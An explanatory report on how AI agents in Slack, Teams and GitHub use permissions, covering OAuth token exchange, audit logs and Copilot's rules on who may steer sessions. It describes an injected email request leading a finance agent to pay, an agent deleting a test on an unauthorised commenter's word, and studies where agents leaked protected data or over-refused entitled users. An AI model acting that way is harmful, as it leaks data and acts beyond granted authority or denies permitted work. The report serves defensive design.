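# AI agents in shared chat and code-hosting tools: whose permissions they use, why seeing is not authorising, and what records of their actions should contain

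## Seeing, asking and being allowed: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide which actions to take in other software, such as reading files, running code, sending messages or changing records. Many agents now work inside the tools that teams share, such as the chat services Slack and Microsoft Teams and the code-hosting service GitHub, where people start them by mentioning them by name. Access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what, developed largely around one person using one program. A shared agent instead works among several people who have different rights but can all write to it and read its answers.

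An agent's work might begin in a Slack channel, a standing chat room whose members can all read and post. Someone reports that invoices carry the wrong date, and colleagues discuss the fault in a thread, the string of replies under that message, until one of them types the agent's name and asks for a fix. The agent reads the thread, looks through the team's repository (the store of code and its change history), edits two files and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge those edits into the main code once somebody has reviewed them. It then posts a link and a short summary in the thread. The person who asked the agent for the fix is the requester, and everything from the request to the result is a session.

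### Accounts and tokens

The agent needed write access, which is permission to push code changes to the repository. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five roles. Read, the lowest, is for people who want to view or discuss a project. Write is for people who actively push code. Admin, the highest, also allows someone to delete the repository.

When a request arrives, GitHub checks who is calling (authentication) and whether that caller may do this particular thing (authorisation). Authorisation also means the earlier act of granting the permission. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, defines the two terms in much the same way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) keeps them separate because an agent can present a valid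 credential and still lack authority for the request it is making.

Programs usually identify themselves with an access token, a secret string sent with each request in place of a password. The service uses the token to determine which account is calling and what it may do. According to Slack's *Tokens*, a bot token belongs to the app, not to a person, while a user token represents a member of the workspace. An app with a user token can see the channels that the member can see, and anything it writes appears as the member's own. Ussery (2026), in *Bot and user tokens explained*, recommends bot tokens for most purposes, partly because an app that runs entirely on one person's user token breaks when the company deactivates their account.

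The account behind the token is called the principal. It is the person, organisation or software identity whose permissions govern the request. When an agent uses a user token, the principal is a person, and colleagues see her name on a message that a program wrote. Security engineers call this impersonation. Under delegation, the token must carry two identities, and the record names both the person and the agent.

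### Four questions

An agent's work raises four questions: who can see the work, who can direct the agent, whose permissions it uses, and who can read the result. When one person talks to an assistant in private, the answer to all four is usually that person. In a shared channel, the answers can differ.

Two hundred people may have visibility, which means they can read the conversation, the files or the agent's steps. Of those, perhaps three have the right to steer the agent, which means giving it instructions it should follow while it runs. The permissions the agent uses may belong to someone in neither group, such as an engineer who set it up and has since changed teams. Everyone with access to the repository can see the agent's pull request, including people outside the channel, and everyone in the channel can see its summary in the thread, even without access to the repository.

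Software can answer these questions separately. A Slack workflow, an automated sequence that a member runs, can read a private channel its bot has not joined only if the person who started it belongs to that channel and either started the workflow there or picked the channel in the workflow's form. Slack calls this "borrowed visibility". It lets the workflow see the channel but not act as the person who ran it. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, Zhou and Zhang (2026) call for a separate decision at every point where data or commands pass from one party to another. They note that access to a document need not include permission to send it to others.

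### Three mistakes

Being able to post where an agent will read the message does not give someone the right to instruct it. According to Packt's *Role-based access*, someone with GitHub's Read role can open issues (pages for reporting bugs and making requests) and comment on both issues and pull requests. So a person who cannot change the code can still write text that an agent with write access will read.

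Such text is context, which the agent may use as information whether or not the person who wrote it may give the agent instructions. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that has permission to send a report to a partner's contact. If a trusted directory lists Alice as the contact, the agent can send her the report under that permission. If a retrieved document contains a request to copy Bob as well, that would be a new disclosure, which the document can't authorise. The model receives both as text. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, found that the model interfaces they tested had no distinct roles for several end users. Software that passes a group conversation to the model has to write the speakers' names into a single user message, and the model must work out from the wording who asked for what.

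Another mistake is to treat the agent's access as if everyone in the channel shared it. South gives the example of a chief financial officer who has an agent answer questions in a channel. The agent can read salary data because the officer can, and it might disclose salaries to the channel even though most members aren't allowed to see them. No permission check has failed, because the officer is allowed to read the data.

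Models do not reliably catch the problem unaided. In one experiment in *EAIR* (2026), a study of agents in company settings, ten models handled personnel, finance and security requests, and agents disclosed protected fields in 73 of 90 runs. The agents had a channel for asking about authorisation, and the researchers observed whether they would use it unprompted. Agents used it in six runs and asked eight questions in all, such as which fiscal year applied. None was about who the requester was or what that person was permitted to receive, and the agents asked all eight after they had already read the protected data.

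Suppose an agent announces a plan in an open channel where forty people could object, nobody does, and it goes ahead. Zhou and Zhang define an approval as an explicit confirmation, by the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or widens what the agent may do. Silence meets no part of this definition. Nobody knows who read the announcement, or whether any of them was entitled to approve it. A team can decide beforehand that the agent may proceed if nobody objects within an hour, but then the authority comes from whoever made that rule, and a later reviewer can check whether that person had the right to make it. Relying on silence is tempting because asking for confirmation is tiresome. South warns, as do Surapani and colleagues, that too many requests lead people to approve without reading.

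### The confused deputy

Programs with more power than their users were a danger before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of its compiler, which translated source code into a form the machine could run, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file called (SYSX)STAT, so the engineers had given it permission to write to any file in its home directory, SYSX. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user learned this name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

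The compiler had its own permission to write that file, and it used that permission for someone else's purpose. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions for someone who lacks them.

Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler cannot refuse every output file in another directory, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It cannot refuse every file in SYSX, because some users have legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL by name, but SYSX holds other sensitive files, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. He attributes the fault to the compiler drawing authority from two sources, its licence and its user, with no way to specify which one to use for a given write. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but soon met programs that needed more than two. Hardy's remedy is the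 capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing records would not have a capability for them.

An agent in a channel is in the compiler's position, but it has more sources of authority and receives much vaguer requests. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for, say, a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the read-only limit. The payment service correctly identifies its caller, receives a valid credential and carries out the request. It has no way to detect that the request came from a stranger's email. Tymshare's user typed the file name into a field meant for file names, whereas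 here the request is a sentence in a document, which a probabilistic model interprets.

### Ana, Ben and Chloe

A small example lets one compute what different designs allow. A company keeps its invoicing code in a private repository. Ana has write access to it, Ben has read access and Chloe has none. All three share a channel with an agent. The agent has an account of its own with read and write access, and the engineer who built it, who is not in the channel, is an administrator of the repository. As sets of permissions:

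- Ana = {read, write}
- Ben = {read}
- Chloe = ∅ (nothing)
- agent = {read, write}
- builder = {read, write, administer}

What each of the three can get done by asking depends on which permissions the agent uses.

| Permissions in use | Ana asks | Ben asks | Chloe asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requester's | read, write | read | nothing |
| The agent's own | read, write | read, write | read, write |
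| The builder's | read, write, administer | read, write, administer | read, write, administer |
| Those that requester and agent both hold | read, write | read | nothing |

When an agent acts as the requester, it uses the permissions of the person who asked. This makes work more convenient but gives nobody any new access. The drawback is that each person has to connect an account first. GitHub, for example, requires every member to authorise an app before it can act for them.

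With an agent identity, where the agent has its own accounts and permissions, Ben can have the agent change code that he could not change himself, and Chloe, who has no access to the repository herself, can have it do anything it is permitted to do. A company may want this, but whoever adds people to the channel is then also giving them access to the repository, perhaps without knowing it.

A builder's connection is a link to the repository that the builder sets up and everyone who runs the agent shares. It has the same effect, but the limit on access is harder to predict. If the company promotes the builder and widens her access, what Chloe can reach through the agent may widen too. Products differ in which of these models they use.

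The last row is the intersection, and in this repository it matches the first row. The two differ when Ana has a permission that the agent lacks. Suppose she can also write to a payroll repository that the agent's account cannot access. An agent acting purely as the requester could change the payroll code for her, but under the intersection it could not access it. GitHub applies the intersection rule to the tokens that let an app act for a user. If the app can access repositories A and B and the user can access B and C, the token can access only B. If the app can write to B but the user can only read it, the token can only read it.

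Using the intersection of permissions would have protected Tymshare's billing records, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its statistics, assuming that ordinary users had no right to write to (SYSX)STAT either. The same limit applies to an agent that has a legitimate job of its own. For example, an agent that keeps its working notes in the repository could not update them during a session that Ben started.

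None of the four rules covers a session in which one person makes the request but several people write in the thread. Suppose Ana asks the agent to carry out whatever people have agreed in the thread, and Ben has written there that the agent should also delete a failing test. Because Ana is the requester, every row of the table gives the agent write access, so it may act on Ben's comment and make a code change that his own account could not have pushed. Preventing this requires a rule about whose instructions the agent may follow, in addition to the rule about permissions.

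### What the agent may post

Suppose the company wants no reader to learn more from the agent than their own access allows. The calculation now runs over everyone who can read the channel, whoever asked. Ana and Ben can each read the channel and the repository, Chloe only the channel:

{channel, repository} ∩ {channel, repository} ∩ {channel} = {channel}

The agent may repeat what is already in the thread but may not post anything from the repository, even if Ana asks, although all four rules let the agent read the code for her. South is referring to this overlap in the salary case, and he reports that agents have no standard method for respecting it.

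Read strictly, the restriction also covers the summary in the opening scene. *MNC* (2026), a proposal for limiting what agents pass on, requires that anything derived from restricted data be shared only with the original audience or a narrower one. A sentence about which file held the bug is derived from the repository, so Chloe should not see it. The agent can answer Ana in a private message. It could also post a bare link, since GitHub checks the access of each person who follows it, or report only that the job is done. The link or the report would still tell Chloe a little, so somebody with authority over the repository must first decide that it is harmless.

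The intersection depends on who is in the channel. Without Chloe, it is {channel, repository}, so the agent may quote code freely. If she joins a week later and the channel shows its history to newcomers, she can read all the code the agent quoted. An agent that checks the member list only when it posts will therefore break the rule when she joins.

Models are inconsistent at enforcing permissions themselves. Yang and colleagues had 26 models guard protected information, such as a salary database, while simulated users with and without authorisation questioned them, sometimes falsely claiming permission. They scored each model out of 100 for privacy (withholding what it should) and utility (answering people who were entitled to an answer). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 on privacy but only 60.4 on utility, because it refused many legitimate requests. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.1 on utility, but its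 privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, came closest to doing both well, with 98.1 on privacy and 92.9 on utility. The people and records were synthetic, so the scores may not carry over to a real office. Yang and colleagues argue that the leaks show a need for authorisation checks outside the model, though written policies and request filtering had mixed effects in their own trials.

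## Access tokens that name both the person and the agent

Any check outside the model has to start by identifying who is asking. If the agent presents Ana's token to the code-hosting service, the token identifies only Ana, while the agent's own token identifies only the agent. OAuth, a widely used framework for giving an application limited access to someone's account without the password, has had a way to send both names since 2020. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines this method and is a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical rules.

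### Impersonation and delegation

Jones and colleagues distinguish impersonation, in which the receiving service cannot tell the agent from the person it acts for, from delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity. A token issued for delegation usually identifies both the person and the agent.

This difference is about who appears in the record, not how much the agent may do. Using a token that identifies only Ana is still impersonation, even if the agent can only read one repository for five minutes. A token that names both Ana and the agent could give the agent all of her access for a month.

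### The exchange, step by step

Suppose Ana asks the agent in the channel to fix the invoice dates. The company runs an authorisation server, which issues tokens, and the exchange goes like this:

1. Ana signs in to an application, which receives a token with her as its subject and passes it to the agent. The token may include an entry called "may_act", which lists the agent as a party entitled to act for her.
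2. The agent obtains a credential of its own, which identifies it as the agent.
3. The agent sends both to the authorisation server, Ana's token as the "subject_token" and its own as the "actor_token". It adds the service it wants to call and the permissions it wants there.
4. The server validates both tokens, can look for the agent under "may_act", and applies the company's policy.
5. If the request passes, the server issues a new token, which the agent presents to the code-hosting service.

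The new token might look like this once decoded:

```
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "code-hosting",
  "exp": 1791367200,
  "scope": "repo:read repo:write",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "channel-agent" }
}
```

The format is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a list of statements, called claims, that the issuer normally signs. "iss" is the issuer, and "aud", for audience, is the service that should accept the token. "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 10:00 UTC on 7 October 2026. "scope" lists the permissions. "sub", the subject, is the person the agent is working for, and "act", the actor, is the agent. The token therefore specifies whose authority the agent is using, which Tymshare's compiler had no way to do for a given write.

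The actor token is optional, and if an agent leaves it out, the server can only issue a token for impersonation. Even if the agent sends both tokens, the server may issue one that names only the person. Customers therefore cannot assume that a vendor that claims to support token exchange will show the agent in its logs.

Jones and colleagues also leave open how a service should combine the names with the scope. A careful service would take the intersection of what the person may do, what the agent may do and what the token lists. If Ben had asked, and his token somehow listed the same scope as Ana's, the result would be

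{read} ∩ {read, write} ∩ {read, write} = {read}

A service that looked only at the scope would let the agent write for him.

### When the agent calls a second agent

Perhaps the agent wants its fix tested and asks another agent that specialises in testing. It calls that agent with a token issued for the purpose, and the testing agent exchanges this for a token that the test service accepts:

```
{
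  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "test-service",
  "exp": 1791367200,
  "scope": "tests:run",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "testing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "channel-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one now making the request, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. The work is still for Ana. Under the standard, the test service may consider only the main claims and the current actor when it decides whether to allow the request. Earlier actors are listed only for information. So the test service cannot refuse the request because the company has barred the channel agent from running tests. The authorisation server has to enforce that ban during the exchange, while the channel agent is still the current actor.

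The history is also reliable only if each server copies it forward correctly. Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving the chain from one exchange to the next or for validating it. They propose six formats, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and in whether a recipient can verify it.

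### What the OpenID Foundation paper recommends

South wants agents to stop impersonating users and use tokens like Ana's instead. He writes that services often log an agent's call exactly as they would log the user's own.

He considers existing OAuth practice sound when an agent works inside one company, uses tools that share a login system, and answers while the user waits. It becomes weaker when a job crosses company boundaries or runs for days.

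Even in a simple job, one of the two names can be lost at the last step. Many agents reach their tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and other software. MCP covers how the agent gets authorisation from such a server, but the server's developer often decides how the server then gets authorisation from a service such as GitHub, and may use an ordinary token with one name in it. Agents that operate a website by clicking don't use these tokens, and their actions on the site are hard to distinguish from the user's.

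South finds no popular protocol for agents that work for a team. He suggests that rules based on the attributes of people and data could help, but he expects complications in any implementation.

### Proposals at the IETF

The IETF proposals written specifically for AI agents are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire within six months unless updated. Several have already lapsed. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) would let the user approve a particular agent. Its "requested_actor" parameter identifies the agent when the application asks for the user's consent, and the agent later proves its identity with an actor token. RFC 8693 has no such consent step. South cites this draft as a model, but it was last revised in August 2025 and expired in February 2026. *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025), which proposed another way for agents to get tokens on behalf of users,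 expired in April 2026.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) has got further towards becoming a standard. Its six authors, whose employers include Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, combine existing standards and define no new protocol. According to the minutes of the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), a June meeting of the working group on identity for software, they object to a tendency to invent protocols for AI, which they see as software like any other. The group has since adopted the draft, and by 9 September its own version had replaced the authors' version. Adoption means the group is working on the text, which is still some way from being a standard.

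Their July draft puts the user in "sub" and the agent in "client_id", the field OAuth already uses for the application requesting a token. Services must use both identities to decide on access, so a service may not check only Ben's scope. The language model must never have access to the credentials, so that an instruction hidden in a document cannot make it reveal them.

Other proposals fill in details. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent structure for the "act" claim across several kinds of token. According to the draft's IETF summary, each deployment decides whether a given agent may act for a given person. A companion draft would have each actor sign its own step. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence of the user's consent. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026)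 covers consent and the narrowing of permissions without adding new token claims.

### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Companies can already buy systems that issue tokens with both identities. One is Microsoft Entra Agent ID, the part of Microsoft's login and access service that gives agents their own identities. Under the procedure in Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*, Ana would sign in to an application, which would send her token to an "agent identity blueprint", a parent application with one or more agents under it. The blueprint presents its own credential and receives an exchange token. The agent can then request a token for the service it needs to reach. Entra follows the same idea as RFC 8693, but according to TrueFoundry, another software vendor, this last request uses a different OAuth request type.

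In the resulting token, "oid" identifies Ana, "azp" or "appid" identifies the agent, and "scp" lists the permissions. The "xms_act_fct" claim has the value 11, which marks the actor as an agent. Microsoft advises services not to base access on the parent application's identifier, because that would let in many agents at once.

Auth0, which also provides login services, does use "act", and has adopted McGuinness's draft. The same two facts can therefore appear in at least four ways:

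| Source | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | "sub" | "act" |
| Kasselman and colleagues | "sub" | "client_id" |
| Microsoft | "oid" | "azp" or "appid" |
| Auth0, on-behalf-of exchange | "sub" | "act", with the originating application nested inside |

An overseer who collects logs from several services has to translate between these before searching for everything the agent did for Ana.

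Microsoft Entra logs when agents sign in, and Microsoft provides audit logs of operations that an agent started or performed in the customer's Entra environment. Petri's *Microsoft Entra Gets New Logging Tools for Agent and Service Monitoring* reports that administrators can filter the sign-ins to show only agents. A dashboard that a developer published on DEV Community shows sign-ins on behalf of users separately, with filters for the agent and the user. An overseer could use these tools to find that the agent obtained access for Ana at nine o'clock, but would need the repository's own log to learn what the agent changed there.

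### One name for a whole thread

All these formats are designed for requests with one person behind them. In the channel, Ana asked the agent to carry out whatever the thread had agreed, but it was Ben who wanted the failing test deleted. The token correctly names Ana, who made the request, and the agent, but it does not name Ben. Adding him under "act" would be wrong, because that claim is for parties who have received authority, and Ben has received none.

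The agent could instead get another token with Ben as the subject and use it for the deletion. A service that checked Ben's permissions would then rightly refuse. But the agent, or the software around it, must first work out which part of the job came from Ben. If it uses Ana's token by mistake, the service receives a valid request and cannot detect the error.

The scope doesn't help, since "repo:write" covers both correcting a date and deleting a test. Kasselman and colleagues call the agent's task its "mission" and expect somebody to translate it into permissions before the agent asks for a token, but they leave the method out of their draft. They do list what an audit log must contain at a minimum:

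- the agent and the person or system it acts for
- the resource, the requested action and the decision
- the time and an identifier that links related requests
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision
- any later revocation or other remedy, and its cause

The list does not include the message that started the work. If a company stored the linking identifier next to Ana's message, an overseer could trace the deletion back to her request. To find Ben's part in it, the company would also have to keep the thread as the agent read it.

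The audience claim identifies the service that should accept the token, not the people who will read the agent's answer. Ana's token lets the agent read the code, and nothing in the token stops the agent from quoting that code where Chloe can see it.

### Narrower grants

The usual reply to a broad token is to issue a smaller one for each task. RFC 8693 lets the agent request particular services and permissions, though the two lists multiply. Suppose the agent needs to write to the code and read from payroll. If it requests both services and both permissions in one token, it is asking for

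{code, payroll} × {read, write} = {read code, write code, read payroll, write payroll}

The agent doesn't need two of these four permissions, and one of those two would let it change payroll. Requesting one token for writing code and another for reading payroll avoids this.

Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens for calls among the internal components of a service. Each token applies to one transaction and fixes its details, so someone who steals it can't use it to raise the amount of a payment. South also describes two token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, whose holder can make a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer. An agent could therefore give its helper read access to one folder even while the authorisation server is offline. South suggests also limiting the number of operations each token allows, since a fast agent can do a lot before the token expires.

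If a task needs more than the agent's token permits, the agent can ask the person for approval. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID standard, sends an approval request to the person's own device with a message explaining the action, and the agent can do other work while it waits. Kasselman and colleagues insist that the approval must lead to a grant from the authorisation server, and that pressing a button in the agent's interface is not enough by itself. By that rule, even a thumbs-up from Ana in the Slack thread would not authorise the action. They also acknowledge that CIBA fits poorly when the need for confirmation arises in the middle of a job, and that this may require further design work.

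South proposes that people approve a task in plain language and that software, perhaps with the help of a model, translate it into precise permissions. Enforcement is then strict even if the agent misunderstands the task. The translation can still go wrong, and an instruction like "do what we agreed in the thread" is especially hard to translate.

Smaller grants limit the damage from a mistake. But even a token that lets the agent edit only one file for ten minutes doesn't specify whose requests to edit that file the agent should follow.

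### When the work outlasts the requester

Suppose the job runs all weekend and Ana's last day at the company is Friday. A token that lasts an hour will expire before the agent finishes. An authorisation server can issue a refresh token, which lets the agent obtain new access tokens while Ana is away, although Jones and colleagues do not expect servers to do this in most exchanges. South prefers to give agents with long tasks a lasting identity separate from the user's. His example is an agent that spends days or weeks setting up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits. Such an agent doesn't need Ana to be signed in, but if it works under its own permissions, they don't automatically end when she leaves.

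Revoking a token does not necessarily cancel the tokens obtained from it, because the exchange in RFC 8693 is a single event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. Suppose the agent exchanges Ana's sign-in token at 09:00 for one that lasts until 10:00, and an administrator revokes the sign-in token at 09:10. The standard does not require the agent's token to stop working. At 09:55 the agent could pass its token to the testing agent, which might exchange it for one that lasts another hour and keep working until 10:55, an hour and 45 minutes after the revocation. An authorisation server can prevent this by cancelling the later tokens as well, or by never letting a new token outlive the old one, but each company has to arrange that itself.

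A service that verifies only a JWT's signature and expiry time will not detect that the token has been revoked. It can find out by asking the authorisation server whether the token is still active, but this requires an extra call. Kasselman and colleagues favour short lifetimes for agents' own credentials, partly as an alternative to explicit revocation. They also point to the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID standard for sending security notices between systems. Their draft makes subscribing to the notices optional, but a system that receives notice of a revocation must enforce it without undue delay. The restricted copies that agents make offline are even harder to revoke, because the issuer may have no record of them, and South calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved.

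South says that cancelling an agent's tokens is not enough if an attacker has taken over the agent itself. The company should also delete the agent's identity and have every connected service remove the agent from its access lists, because the attacker may otherwise use the old registration to get back in.

If the company revokes every permission that came from Ana when she leaves, the agent stops with the invoices half corrected. If it leaves the permissions in place, the agent goes on changing code on behalf of someone who no longer works there. Another person with write access could take over the task and approve a new token, and the log would then record when responsibility passed to them. Ben could not do this, because he can only read the repository. None of these token formats specifies who should take over, so the team has to decide that before the agent starts.

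## GitHub Copilot in Slack and Teams: from the requester's account to the app's own

GitHub Copilot is GitHub's set of AI programming tools. One of them, the cloud agent, works on a remote machine and delivers its changes as a pull request. People can start it from Slack or Teams by typing @GitHub and a task. At first, the agent used the permissions of whoever asked. Since August 2026, it has opened pull requests under the app's own name when the request comes from a shared conversation, although GitHub still checks the requester's access.

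### Acting as the requester

GitHub brought its Copilot coding agent to Teams in September 2025 and to Slack the following month. According to GitHub's *Work with Copilot coding agent in Slack* (2025), users linked their GitHub accounts, assigned a task by mentioning @GitHub in a thread, and got a reply when the pull request was ready.

Linking an account gives the app a good deal of access. GitHub's list of permissions for Slack includes reading code, writing to repository contents so that the app can open Copilot's pull requests, and reading and changing workflows so that it can start agent sessions.

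The launch post did not specify whose permissions the agent would use, but the June 2026 version of GitHub's *Integrating Copilot cloud agent with Slack* specified that Copilot used the permissions of the requester's linked account for any action it took. The requester also needed write access to the repository, so Ana could start a session and Ben could not. According to GitHub's security documentation from the same month, commits (the saved changes that make up a pull request) still showed the agent's role, with Copilot as author and the requester as co-author.

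### Two identities

In August 2026 GitHub announced that issues and pull requests created from a Slack conversation would carry the Copilot app's identity. Workspaces with a version of the app from before 19 August have to upgrade to get the new features and permissions, according to Slack's app directory.

By November GitHub had rewritten the Slack documentation. According to the new version, Copilot still uses the permissions of the requester's linked account in a direct message, but it creates pull requests under the app's identity in a channel or group thread. The same request from Ana therefore leaves a different record depending on where she types it.

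GitHub stresses that sessions are now shared but does not otherwise explain the change. One person's name would be a poor fit for a pull request that five people had shaped through discussion.

To stop the app's identity from opening the code to people like Chloe, GitHub checks whoever gives the instruction. That person needs write access to every repository in the session. For repositories that an enterprise owns, administrators also choose which ones the Slack app can reach. What Ana can have Copilot change there is

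{repositories Ana can write to} ∩ {repositories the app can access}

For code changes, this has the same result as the intersection rule, except that the pull request belongs to the app.

If Ana leaves on Friday with the invoices half corrected, any colleague with the necessary write access can take over, because people can steer sessions they did not start. GitHub does not specify what happens to a running session when the company removes the account of the person who started it.

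The documentation no longer includes a human check before an issue is created. In the June version, Copilot drafted the issue, and the requester read the draft and clicked a button to create it. In the current version, Copilot creates the issue itself and replies with a link. The requester must still have permission to create issues in that repository, which Ben's Read role gives him.

### Who can start and steer a session

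A session in Slack can cover up to 11 repositories, all with the same owner. Anyone who wants to start or steer it needs write access to all of them, so each added repository can reduce the number of people in control. Suppose a second engineer, Dan, can write to the invoicing code but not to payroll, while Ana can write to both. If Ana starts a session on both repositories, the people who may steer it are

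{Ana, Dan} ∩ {Ana} = {Ana}

Dan cannot steer even the invoicing half of the job, which he is allowed to change. Splitting the job into two sessions would let him help with that half.

Slack guests, who have limited membership of a workspace, cannot start or steer sessions. Neither can outside collaborators, who have access to particular repositories of an organisation without being members of it. This is stricter than the write-access rule, because a freelance developer may be able to push code to the invoicing repository but still be unable to have Copilot do it from Slack.

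Channel settings, including the default model and default repositories, apply to everyone who uses Copilot in the channel. Copilot uses the default repositories when a prompt names none. If a channel has no default repository, Copilot adopts the one from the first session there. The defaults do not give anyone new access, because a requester must be able to write to all of them, but adding a repository can stop some people from relying on them. If a colleague adds payroll, which Dan cannot write to, Dan must name the invoicing repository in his prompt to ask for a change to the invoices. A running session keeps the repositories it started with.

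Copilot can also use outside tools through MCP servers. A repository administrator chooses the servers, tools and credentials for a repository, and Copilot can then use them whenever it works there. This arrangement works much like a builder's connection. Servers that Ana configures in her own settings are available only in sessions she starts.

That last rule depends on who started the session, but other people may be steering it. GitHub's wording does not rule out Dan joining a session that Ana started on the invoicing code and asking Copilot to look something up through her server. Ana would be wise to assume that anyone who can steer her session may be able to use her tools.

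Copilot's memory, which is still in public preview, has similar limits. Facts about a repository apply only to later work in that repository, and a person's preferences apply only to that person's interactions.

### The August announcement and the written rule

GitHub's August post described a more open arrangement, in which Copilot can open a code channel (a Slack channel for one task) and anyone could join it from the original thread, add context, redirect the approach or stop the session. Slack's help page also describes the whole team directing the agent. Slack reports that Copilot opens a code channel in 30% of its agent sessions, so the difference matters fairly often.

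Slack does not enforce the stricter rule. *A Code Channel Is Just a Channel*, published by Slack, explains that the agent receives messages from every member of the channel and that the agent's maker decides which ones it acts on. Any limit on steering therefore has to come from GitHub's software.

The August post and the documentation are compatible if "redirect" meant only that anyone can argue for a different approach and Copilot will consider it. The post also said that existing GitHub permissions would still limit what Copilot does. The documentation is the better guide because it is later and states exactly who may steer. An administrator who relies on that limit can test it by having someone without write access try to steer a harmless session.

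The documentation has no rule for who may stop a session. Letting anyone do so is reasonable, since a mistaken stop wastes some work but leaves the code unchanged.

The launch post by Steigman and Bowman (2026), in *Slack Code*, also promotes having people without technical knowledge explain a problem in plain language, get GitHub's agent to draft a fix and then tag an engineer to review it. But GitHub's rules require those people to have write access to the repository. The company can either have an engineer start the session for them or give them write access they don't otherwise need.

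The second choice affects more than Copilot. A support worker with write access can push code herself. Her approval may also count towards merging someone else's change, because required approvals come from people with write permission, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*.

### The rules in Teams

In July 2026, before the August change, GitHub's *Integrating Copilot cloud agent with Teams* described much the same conditions as for Slack. People with write access could start the agent, and it used everyone else's messages as context. By September, GitHub had changed the agent in Teams to work as it did in Slack, using the requester's linked account in direct messages and the app's identity in shared conversations.

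The rule on steering is looser, or at least less clear. Only people with write access can trigger changes, and guests and outside collaborators can neither start nor steer a session. But GitHub does not require write access for steering in Teams, as it does in Slack. In its August announcement for Teams, GitHub (2026) invited anyone in the conversation to "help plan or steer the work". Ben, an ordinary member with read access, can apparently steer the planning, while Ana has to trigger the changes. Once Copilot is editing files, it is hard to tell where planning ends.

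GitHub is stricter on its own site. According to GitHub's guide to reviewing Copilot's work, the agent responds only to pull request comments from people with write access.

| | Slack channel | Teams channel | Pull request comments on GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to have Copilot change code | Write access to every selected repository | Write access to the repository | Write access to the repository |
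| Needed to steer | Write access to every selected repository | Closed to guests and outside collaborators; no stated need for write access | Write access to the repository |
| What people without write access contribute | Context | Context | Nothing, because GitHub withholds their comments |

### How Chloe shapes Ana's pull request

Chloe works in customer support and is a full member of the Slack workspace. In the channel she writes that customers in New Zealand are getting invoices dated a day early and that the date should follow the customer's time zone. Then she types "@GitHub please fix this". Copilot should not start changing code, because she lacks write access.

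Ana sees the thread and types "@GitHub fix the invoice dates". She does have write access, so the session begins. Copilot takes the whole thread as context, finds Chloe's suggestion there and changes the code to use the customer's time zone. It opens a pull request under the app's identity and posts a link.

Ana never mentioned time zones. Chloe made that design decision, even though she could not have started the session or opened the pull request. She may be wrong, if the company's accountants need every invoice to carry the date at head office. GitHub intends this kind of influence and tells people without write access that they can help guide Copilot by writing in the thread. Their input can be useful because someone like Chloe knows what customers are complaining about, and Ana may not.

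The thread also ends up in the repository. GitHub warns that Copilot stores the context in whatever it creates. A reviewer can use it to trace the time-zone idea to its source, but people who were never in the channel can read it too. If the channel is private and the repository public, anyone on the internet could read it.

GitHub suggests sending the app a direct message to limit the context. This also switches Copilot to the requester's own account, so Ana cannot use a direct message to keep the discussion out of the pull request and still have the app as its author.

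On its own site, GitHub never passes the agent comments from people without write access. If Ben, who lacks it, writes "use the customer's time zone" under a pull request, Copilot will not receive the comment, though it would if he wrote the same words in the Slack thread. Reading whole Slack threads is hard to reconcile with GitHub's principle that agents should gather context only from authorised users, which Zhade (2025) sets out in *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure*. GitHub may accept this because a company decides who joins its workspace, whereas strangers can comment on a public repository.

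### Separating steering from context

GitHub can reliably check who sends an instruction. Software outside the model can check whether the sender's linked account has write access, and the wording of Chloe's message can't change the result. But once Ana has started the session, the model receives both her request and Chloe's message as text.

The software could label each message with its sender's permissions and tell the model to take instructions only from people who can write to the repository. GitHub's Slack documentation does not describe such labels. They might help, but the model would still have to act on them, and the trials by Yang and colleagues suggest that models are uneven at following rules about who is entitled to what.

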